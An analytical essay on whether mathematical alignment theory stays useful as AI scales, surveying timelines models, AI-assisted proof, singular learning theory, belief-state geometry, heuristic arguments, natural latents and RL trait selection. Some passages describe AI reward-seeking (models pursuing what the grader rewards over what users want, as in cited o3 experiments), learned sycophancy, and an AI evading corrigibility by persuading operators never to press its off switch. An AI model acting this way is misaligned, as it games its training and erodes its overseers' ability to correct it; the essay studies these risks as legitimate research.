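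Theory can also be a hedge against a change of paradigm. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a discussion of the critique, quotes a 2017 argument by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. She thought a line of research was worthwhile if it helped to cover the space of reasonable assumptions, and that MIRI's relied on a combination of assumptions no other group was exploring. This justifies a modest amount of theory, even for someone who expects scaling to succeed. But the hedge is weaker than it looks, because most candidates for the next paradigm are also learning systems whose contents nobody will write by hand. LeCun's world models and Byrnes's brain-like algorithm might separate beliefs from goals more clearly than a language model does, but that separation may not match the one in anyone's theory.

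### The problem of time

All these replies depend on theorists finishing before developers build AGI. Deconfusion tends to be slow, and much of it is serial, because researchers often cannot state the next question until they have answered the last one. A theory that needs five such steps of three years each takes 15 years, and hiring ten times as many people may shorten that very little.

In 2016 Soares described the "very ambitious" benchmark he had set the year before for a large part of this work, that of developing a fully naturalized AIXI by 2020. AIXI stands outside the world it models, whereas a naturalized version would be part of that world and face all the problems of embedded agency. He thought logical induction was a promising step, but 2020 passed without such a theory. Some people in the field conclude from this pace that one more person would do more good by helping to slow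 AI down. *My research agenda in agent foundations* takes this view, and gives personal talent as the only reason for continuing with theory.

A simple model separates the problem of time from the argument for irrelevance:

value = P(finished in time) × P(applies to the systems built) × P(used)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier conditions being met. Dewey's 20 percent roughly covers the last two factors, because he assumed the research had already matured. All the numbers below are invented.

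| World | Finished in time | Applies | Used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, AGI soon | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Scaling, AGI late | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Breakthrough, AGI soon | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Breakthrough, AGI late | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

People who compare a scaling world with a breakthrough world usually assume that scaling would produce AGI sooner, so they are comparing the top and bottom rows. Theory is worth eight times as much in the bottom row, but a factor of four comes from having longer to work and only a factor of two from theory fitting the system better. Theory would therefore be worth more if scaling took until 2050 than if somebody made the crucial discovery next year.

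The chance that developers use the theory is the same in every row because it depends on whether they want it and have the resources to apply it. Competition could lower that chance, but companies could compete just as hard over a conceptual breakthrough. So in this model, scaling reduces the value of theory only by shortening timelines or making the theory less applicable. Someone who thinks scaling does not shorten timelines, and that the theory describes learned systems as well as it describes designed ones, has no reason to value theory less because of scaling.

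If there is a 75 percent chance that scaling produces AGI soon and a 25 percent chance of a late breakthrough, the expected value is 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.0275. About 73 percent of that comes from the breakthrough scenario, even though it is less likely. A theorist could therefore reasonably plan for a breakthrough while expecting AGI to come from scaling.

The formula leaves out how much good the theory does if developers use it. The argument from opacity can justify a higher estimate of that benefit, but not of the chance of success. If an opaque AGI made a working theory four times as valuable, the top row would rise from 0.01 to 0.04, half the value of the bottom row.

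### Can AI supply the missing time?

The AI capabilities that have left theorists less time might also help them work faster. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a forum post from December 2024, observed that people in AI safety mostly saw theory as promising only if AGI was far away. It argued that mathematical ability would improve especially quickly because proof checkers, which either accept or reject a proof, provide a clean training signal.

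That forecast was right. In September 2026, before AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, 25 Fields medalists signed a declaration that language models could already solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, published the declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

Some alignment researchers already use this ability. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes work by Resolution, an AI safety startup that wanted a computer-checked proof of resolution of singularities, a large theorem from geometry, as a basis for research on how neural networks learn. One researcher worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan divided into small steps, which an orchestrating agent then assigned to other agents. The agents wrote about 600,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean in about a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. The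 company says the library has already helped it extend the theory. But the plan closely followed the existing literature, which gave the agents the results to prove and roughly how to prove them.

Language models have been less useful for new concepts. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a forum thread from 2026, a theorist reported that his colleague David Lorell tried to hand work to language models about once a day. The models were good at finding known facts and could sometimes complete a dense proof by combining them. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", because the words sounded relevant but made no sense together. In a later update, it was still unclear whether newer models were better at novel work, though they had improved at what they already did fairly well.

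Mathematicians describe a similar imbalance. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimated a productivity gain of about 50 percent. AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours, but finding ideas for theorems and organizing the results still take time. A 50 percent gain would shorten a 15-year programme to 10 years, and the gain will probably grow as models improve.

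AI also speeds up AGI development. Suppose alignment theory will take 15 years and AGI is 8 years away. If AI doubles the pace of both, the theory takes 7.5 years and AGI arrives in 4, so the theory is still late. Theorists gain only if AI helps them more than it helps developers. Proof checkers give theorists some advantage by providing clean feedback, but developers also get clean feedback from benchmarks and pretraining loss.

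Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, was hopeful because an AI had done superhuman research before AI systems had broad autonomy in the real world, and had worked hard on a very long problem without hacking anyone or quietly choosing an easier one. A similar system might do safety research while people can still control it. A commenter called Random Developer questioned whether robust alignment is possible, and suspected that a superhuman alignment researcher would report that it isn't. Snider's example doesn't address this doubt, because mathematicians had a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years before AI proved it, and alignment has no such statement.

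Writing a good definition may be the hardest part of alignment theory. Suppose a theorist defines an agent as corrigible if it never blocks its off switch. An AI might correctly prove that a design satisfies this definition, even though the design persuades its operators never to press the switch, or gives its task to another program that has no switch. The theorist could add that the agent must not manipulate anyone, but the definition would then have to distinguish manipulation from good advice, such as a warning not to switch off a system during surgery. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions capture what people care about.

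According to a comment in *A brief case for theorems*, stating a theorem can be most of the work. Bessis (2026) gives an example in *The fall of the theorem economy*. The theorem he considers his second best is shockingly easy to prove once the preliminaries are right.

AI can invent mathematical objects as well as proofs, as it did with the strange new code in its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. That code could be judged by whether it made the proof work. *Using LLM's for AI Foundation research* proposes a way to search for new concepts without a fixed target. It assumes that problems such as corrigibility have simple mathematical solutions, like logical induction, that experts can recognize within days even if they would struggle to find them. An AI would generate simple structures and favour those with many short, useful theorems. To measure a theorem's usefulness, one could add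 it to the assumptions, ask the AI to prove or disprove random statements, and count how often the AI uses it. People would then add requirements and look through the results.

As the proposal notes, the false statement 1 = 2 would score extremely well on this measure, because anything follows from a contradiction. A consistency check would help, but making the search favour structures related to agents would be harder. The search might also find a simple recipe for a dangerous AI, so the proposal recommends giving the results to people who will not rush to run them.

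The assumption that experts can recognize a good idea in this field is also doubtful. Open Philanthropy's reviewers read five of MIRI's papers and saw little in them that would reduce the risk. If the reviewers were wrong, experts do not reliably recognize good ideas. If they were right, experts can recognize good ideas, but several years of human work had produced few. An AI search would help much more in the second case.

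Theory meant for deconfusion has a further limit, because people have to understand the result. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch expect AI to produce a great deal of interesting mathematics, and want mathematicians to spend more of their time interpreting it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied to the Fields medallists that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, although its proof is thousands of pages long and none of them can fully absorb it alone.

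Engineers who want a guarantee for a system built to a precise specification could rely on an AI proof of that length. They would need to understand its definitions and assumptions, but could leave the rest to the proof checker. Researchers who want to stop being confused about agency couldn't delegate this way, so their progress would still depend on how fast people can learn.

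## What has theory explained about trained networks?

One reader of Altair's post on agent foundations argued that theorists should test their ideas on language models, since anyone can study them. Several groups now do something similar, starting from mathematics, as MIRI did, but studying trained networks or the training process. Their results are more direct evidence of whether theory can apply to scaled systems than arguments about what MIRI had in mind in 2014.

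### Stages of training

Gwern suggested that a network learns a general procedure for addition because the procedure takes up less of the network than a list of answers would. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a way to measure how much of a network a solution takes up.

In a large network, many changes to the parameters leave the loss the same. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how much of this freedom there is around a solution. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

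V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

If a network with two parameters, x and y, has the loss x² + y², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² and y has no effect, they fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. A lower λ therefore means a simpler solution, in this case one that fixes one parameter instead of two.

Watanabe proved that an ideal Bayesian learner with n training examples prefers the region of parameter settings where

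F = nL + λ log n

is lowest, with L the average loss there. The first term grows faster than the second, so the learner starts with simple solutions and moves to complicated ones when it has enough data to justify them. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 30. The learner prefers the simple one until it has seen about 20,000 examples, then switches abruptly.

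Companies train networks by gradient descent, which is not Bayesian inference, so researchers have to test by experiment whether real training has similar stages. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. They estimated λ throughout training and marked a new stage wherever the estimate levelled off. They then looked for changes in what the network could do.

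| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in λ | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | To link each token to the one before it |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | To continue a sequence it has already seen in the passage |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant that they could identify |

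The two halves of a mechanism called the induction circuit form in the third and fourth stages. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a passage and "Harry" appears again later, the circuit predicts "Potter". Other researchers had already discovered this circuit by studying the internals of small transformers. It is encouraging that a single number containing no information about language was enough to identify the period when the circuit forms.

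The theory explains less than the table might suggest. In the third stage, the loss and λ both fell. A solution with lower loss and lower λ has a lower F for any n, so the formula does not explain why the network found it late. In a second network, which Hoogland and colleagues trained on a regression task, λ also fell in one stage, by 44.1. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers have matched changes in λ to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet predicted such a transition in advance.

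Some of this work is now moving from observing networks' internal structure to controlling it. *Patterning* (2026) treats choosing training data as the reverse of interpretability, starting with the desired internal structure and looking for data that will produce it. The main tool is a set of measurements called susceptibilities, which relate changes in the data to changes in structure. λ matters here because it determines which algorithm a Bayesian learner favours when several have the same loss. Developers would like this kind of control because two networks can behave identically in training for different reasons. The research is still about developing the method and is far from providing a recipe for training a commercial model.

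### What a predictor has to keep track of

Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that dates from the late 1980s, asks what a system must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Suppose a hidden machine produces a sequence of symbols, and its next symbol depends on which internal state it is in. An observer who cannot see the state should keep a probability for each one. This list of probabilities is the belief state, and Bayes's rule updates it after each symbol x:

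b′(j) = Σ b(i) P(x, j | i) / P(x)

The sum runs over the possible states i. Here b(i) is the old probability of state i, and P(x, j | i) is the chance that a machine in state i prints x and moves to state j.

A machine prints 0, then 1, then a random binary digit, and repeats. An observer who starts with no idea of the machine's position and sees a 1 should think it twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit. The observer should therefore expect a random digit next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If another 1 follows, it must be the random digit, and the observer knows the machine's position from then on.

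With three hidden states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle. For some machines, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern with ever finer detail. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the output of such a machine, giving it only the symbols. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), the network's residual stream (the numbers that each layer reads and adds to) still contained a linear image of the belief states, including the fractal.

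This is some of the cleanest evidence that a theory can describe the inside of a trained network, because the shape can be calculated from the machine alone. It also bears on the argument that agent foundations fails because language models have no separate world model. Training gave this network a representation of beliefs that a linear map can read, even though nobody designed one into it.

Later work has made the theory fit transformers more closely. Bayes's rule works through a sequence one symbol at a time, while an attention layer combines information from many earlier symbols at once. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) works out how this constraint on attention changes the ideal updates and supports the account with experiments. *Beliefs in feedback* considers interacting agents and factored representations, in which a network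 tracks different parts of a situation separately. For example, a joint belief about two agents with three hidden states each takes 8 independent numbers, while two separate beliefs take only 4 but leave out any correlation between the agents.

The method works only when researchers already know the hidden states of the process being modeled. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text, so nobody can calculate the beliefs a commercial language model should represent. For the same reason, the theory has so far been more useful for understanding networks than for checking them before release.

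*Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) approaches the same subject through control theory. Classical results show that belief states and a model of the environment are enough for optimal behaviour, but leave open whether an agent could do equally well without them. According to a 1970 theorem, a good controller must contain a model of what it controls, but the theorem's definition of a model was so loose that an agent that always takes the same action could count as having one. Nayebi takes inspiration from a stronger 2025 result by Richens and colleagues. They proved that in a fully observed environment, an agent with a deterministic policy must contain a good estimate of how its actions change the world if it performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently varied family.

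A theorem like this applies to any architecture, as Altair hoped a theory of agency would. But its condition is hard for real models to meet, because they do well on many goals and badly on others, and the theorem implies little about an agent that fails some of them.

### Estimating behaviour without running the network

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies what it calls heuristic arguments. Developers usually check a model by running it on many inputs and counting the failures. If a disastrous failure happens once in a billion uses, a test of a million inputs will almost certainly miss it. ARC wants to estimate the probability of such failures by reasoning from the network's parameters.

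Exact proofs about large networks are usually infeasible, so a heuristic argument starts by assuming that quantities are independent and revises its estimate when someone finds a connection between them. Suppose one part of a network is active on 10 percent of inputs and another on 5 percent. The first estimate is that both are active together on 0.5 percent of inputs. If an analyst finds that both respond to the same feature of the input, the estimate goes up. Like logical induction, the approach is meant to give sensible estimates of facts that nobody has time to calculate.

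In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) apply this to multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. A single unit that passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero illustrates the basic step. If its input follows a standard bell curve, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate of that average from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

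The method handles a whole network by carrying a description of its activity from layer to layer. The description consists of cumulants, which include the averages, the correlations between units, and corrections for departures from a bell curve. Keeping more corrections takes more computation and, in a wide enough network, makes the answer more accurate. The best version of the method reaches a small mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of units in the network's width, compared with n²/ε² for sampling.

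In networks 256 units wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, it began to do worse than sampling when it kept the most corrections. It did especially well on rare events. Using as much compute as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent. A tester who ran the network 5,695 times would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing such an event.

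All these networks had random parameters. Training gives the parameters the structure that makes a network useful or dangerous. Wu and colleagues think a method for trained networks would probably need access to the history of the training run. They did successfully use their estimates to train a network 8 units wide to imitate a random one 16 units wide, though this was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent.

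The potential benefit for alignment is large, because a developer could train a model to avoid a disaster that never occurred during training. ARC conjectures more generally that this kind of reasoning can match any estimation method if the reasoner knows how the network got its parameters. If so, one could, for example, estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. The results on random networks make the conjecture a little more believable, but I would not put much weight on them until the method works on a trained network.

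### Concepts that two minds would share

Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell ask when two minds that model the world differently must still share a concept. For example, a developer who wants an AI to protect trees needs something in the AI's model to correspond to a person's idea of a tree. In *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant and Demski describe the failure of this correspondence as an ontological crisis.

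Wentworth and Lorell's answer is the natural latent. A latent variable is one that a mind infers and does not observe directly. It is natural with respect to two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once one knows the variable, X₁ contains no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: one can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The bias of a coin approximately meets both conditions. If we split 10,000 flips into two halves and already know the bias, we learn nothing more about the second half from the first. We can also estimate the bias from either half with a standard error of at most about 0.7 percentage points. The exact order of heads and tails fails the second condition because we can't recover it from half of the flips.

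The main theorem concerns two agents that make the same predictions about the same observations. If one agent uses a variable A that satisfies mediation, and the other uses a variable B that satisfies redundancy, then A determines B. The proof is short. One can calculate B from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. Once A is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are independent too. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so knowing A leaves no uncertainty about B. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version in which the conditions hold only approximately, which any real application would need.

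If a person's concept of a tree is natural in this sense, any AI that predicts the same observations and has a variable that mediates between them must have the information in that concept. The theorem doesn't show where in a network the information is or how hard it would be to extract. It is also unclear whether the concepts that matter most for alignment, such as consent or manipulation, satisfy redundancy. The evidence for the theory is mainly theorems and simple examples, with no experiment on trained networks comparable to the fractal experiment. The theory has not changed how companies train or check models.

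### Why unrewarded traits spread

Reinforcement learning can change habits that the reward never mentions, and two papers from late 2026 describe how. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation for the change in any trait's average level T and found that biologists already had it. George Price had published it in 1970 to describe natural selection:

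ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here, s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. The second term is zero when the trait is a property of the text itself, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers are flattering, and a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as probable on average. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so flattery rises to 24 percent. The increase is the same whether the reward was for flattery or for something that tends to accompany it.

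In the main experiment, a language model with half a billion parameters answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a suggested answer from the user. Training rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. For a weak model choosing among four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing. The equation closely matched the growth of this habit over 100 training steps.

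That close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the Price equation is true by definition for any change in probabilities, and calculating ω requires the model from after the training step. The experiment shows that Soubki and colleagues can measure selection accurately from samples. To forecast which traits will spread, a theory must also explain what determines ω.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy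 is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that.

A forum post, *Physics of RL*, contains a toy model that helps to explain the prediction. Let p be the probability that a model reasons about its reward, S its average reward when it does, and G its average reward when it relies on habits specific to the task. The expected reward is

R = pS + (1 − p)G

If S is larger than G, training raises p at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(S − G). If p starts near zero, it rises very slowly at first, and meanwhile the model's ordinary behavior improves and may close the gap between S and G.

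The variety of training environments affects which strategy wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training lasts 100,000 steps. If the steps are split evenly among ten environments, each gets 10,000, which is plenty to learn good habits for that environment. With 10,000 environments, each gets only 10 steps, so a habit that works in just one has little time to develop. Reward-seeking, the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, gets practice from all 100,000 steps in both cases. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking win even when it starts out very rare, and the number of environments required follows a power law in its starting probability.

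The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including that each answer either involves reward-seeking or doesn't. Variety should also favour harmless general skills, such as careful arithmetic, so a developer can't tell from the prediction alone which general strategy training will favour. The prediction is still uncomfortable, because companies add environments to make their models more general.

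Existing experiments don't isolate the effect of the number of training environments. In July 2026, Apollo and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to choose the behavior the grader rewarded. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways, and neither study varied the number of environments while holding everything else constant.

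### Where the ideas came from

Only the work on natural latents came directly out of agent foundations. Wentworth began by asking how an agent's concepts refer to the world, and later asked what the answer implies for neural networks. ARC's work is more closely related to MIRI's than its subject suggests, since both groups wanted a theory of reasonable belief about mathematical facts. But Christiano came to this work from research on prosaic AGI, and the techniques for random networks come largely from probability and statistical physics.

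The other theories existed before anyone applied them to language models. Watanabe's theory covers statistical models in general and uses algebraic geometry. Physicists studying complex systems developed computational mechanics, and the Price equation comes from evolutionary biology. The research on reward-seeking drew on an informal argument called the behavioral selection model and on observed cases of reward-seeking in real models.

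This pattern supports one part of the case for theory, because mathematics that people developed without knowing about transformers describes some of what happens inside them, as Altair's comparison with Turing suggests it would. It supports MIRI's original agenda much less, because the theories with the best experimental results are not about ideal agents, and their supporters made them useful by testing them on networks. Someone who funded only agent foundations in 2014 would have paid for little of this work.

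### Alignment methods that needed no theory

A sceptic can point out that the methods companies rely on most were developed without any of these theories. Christiano and his colleagues helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback by experiment in 2017, several years before ARC existed. Developers also train models on written principles, attack the models to find weaknesses, and read their reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. All of these methods work to some extent without anyone knowing the model's learning coefficient.

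Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the insides of networks, moved away from its ambition to reverse-engineer them fully. The team now picks problems that bear directly on making AGI go well and measures its progress by experiment. The team changed because researchers with a practical target find out fairly soon whether an idea helps. That reason also applies to mathematical theory, though the change itself concerned only one approach to interpretability.

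Defenders of theory reply that the failures of these methods need explaining. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most alignment methods work indirectly, by changing the data a model learns from. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines how the model behaves in new situations. Developers control the data and observe some of the behavior, so they can't tell in advance whether a model has learned the intended lesson or another one that fits the same data. The paper also considers the objections that alignment may not require understanding this process and that nobody may be able to understand it.

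I find the reply convincing as a description of the problem. Sycophancy, for instance, is a failure of training that seemed to reward the right thing. But a theory has to do better than the explanation people already have. Developers could guess without the Price equation that a model might learn to agree with people if people reward agreement. It is harder to guess how much reward-seeking would increase if they went from 100 environments to 10,000 at the same cost. An experiment could measure that on an open model, and the result would affect how companies design training.
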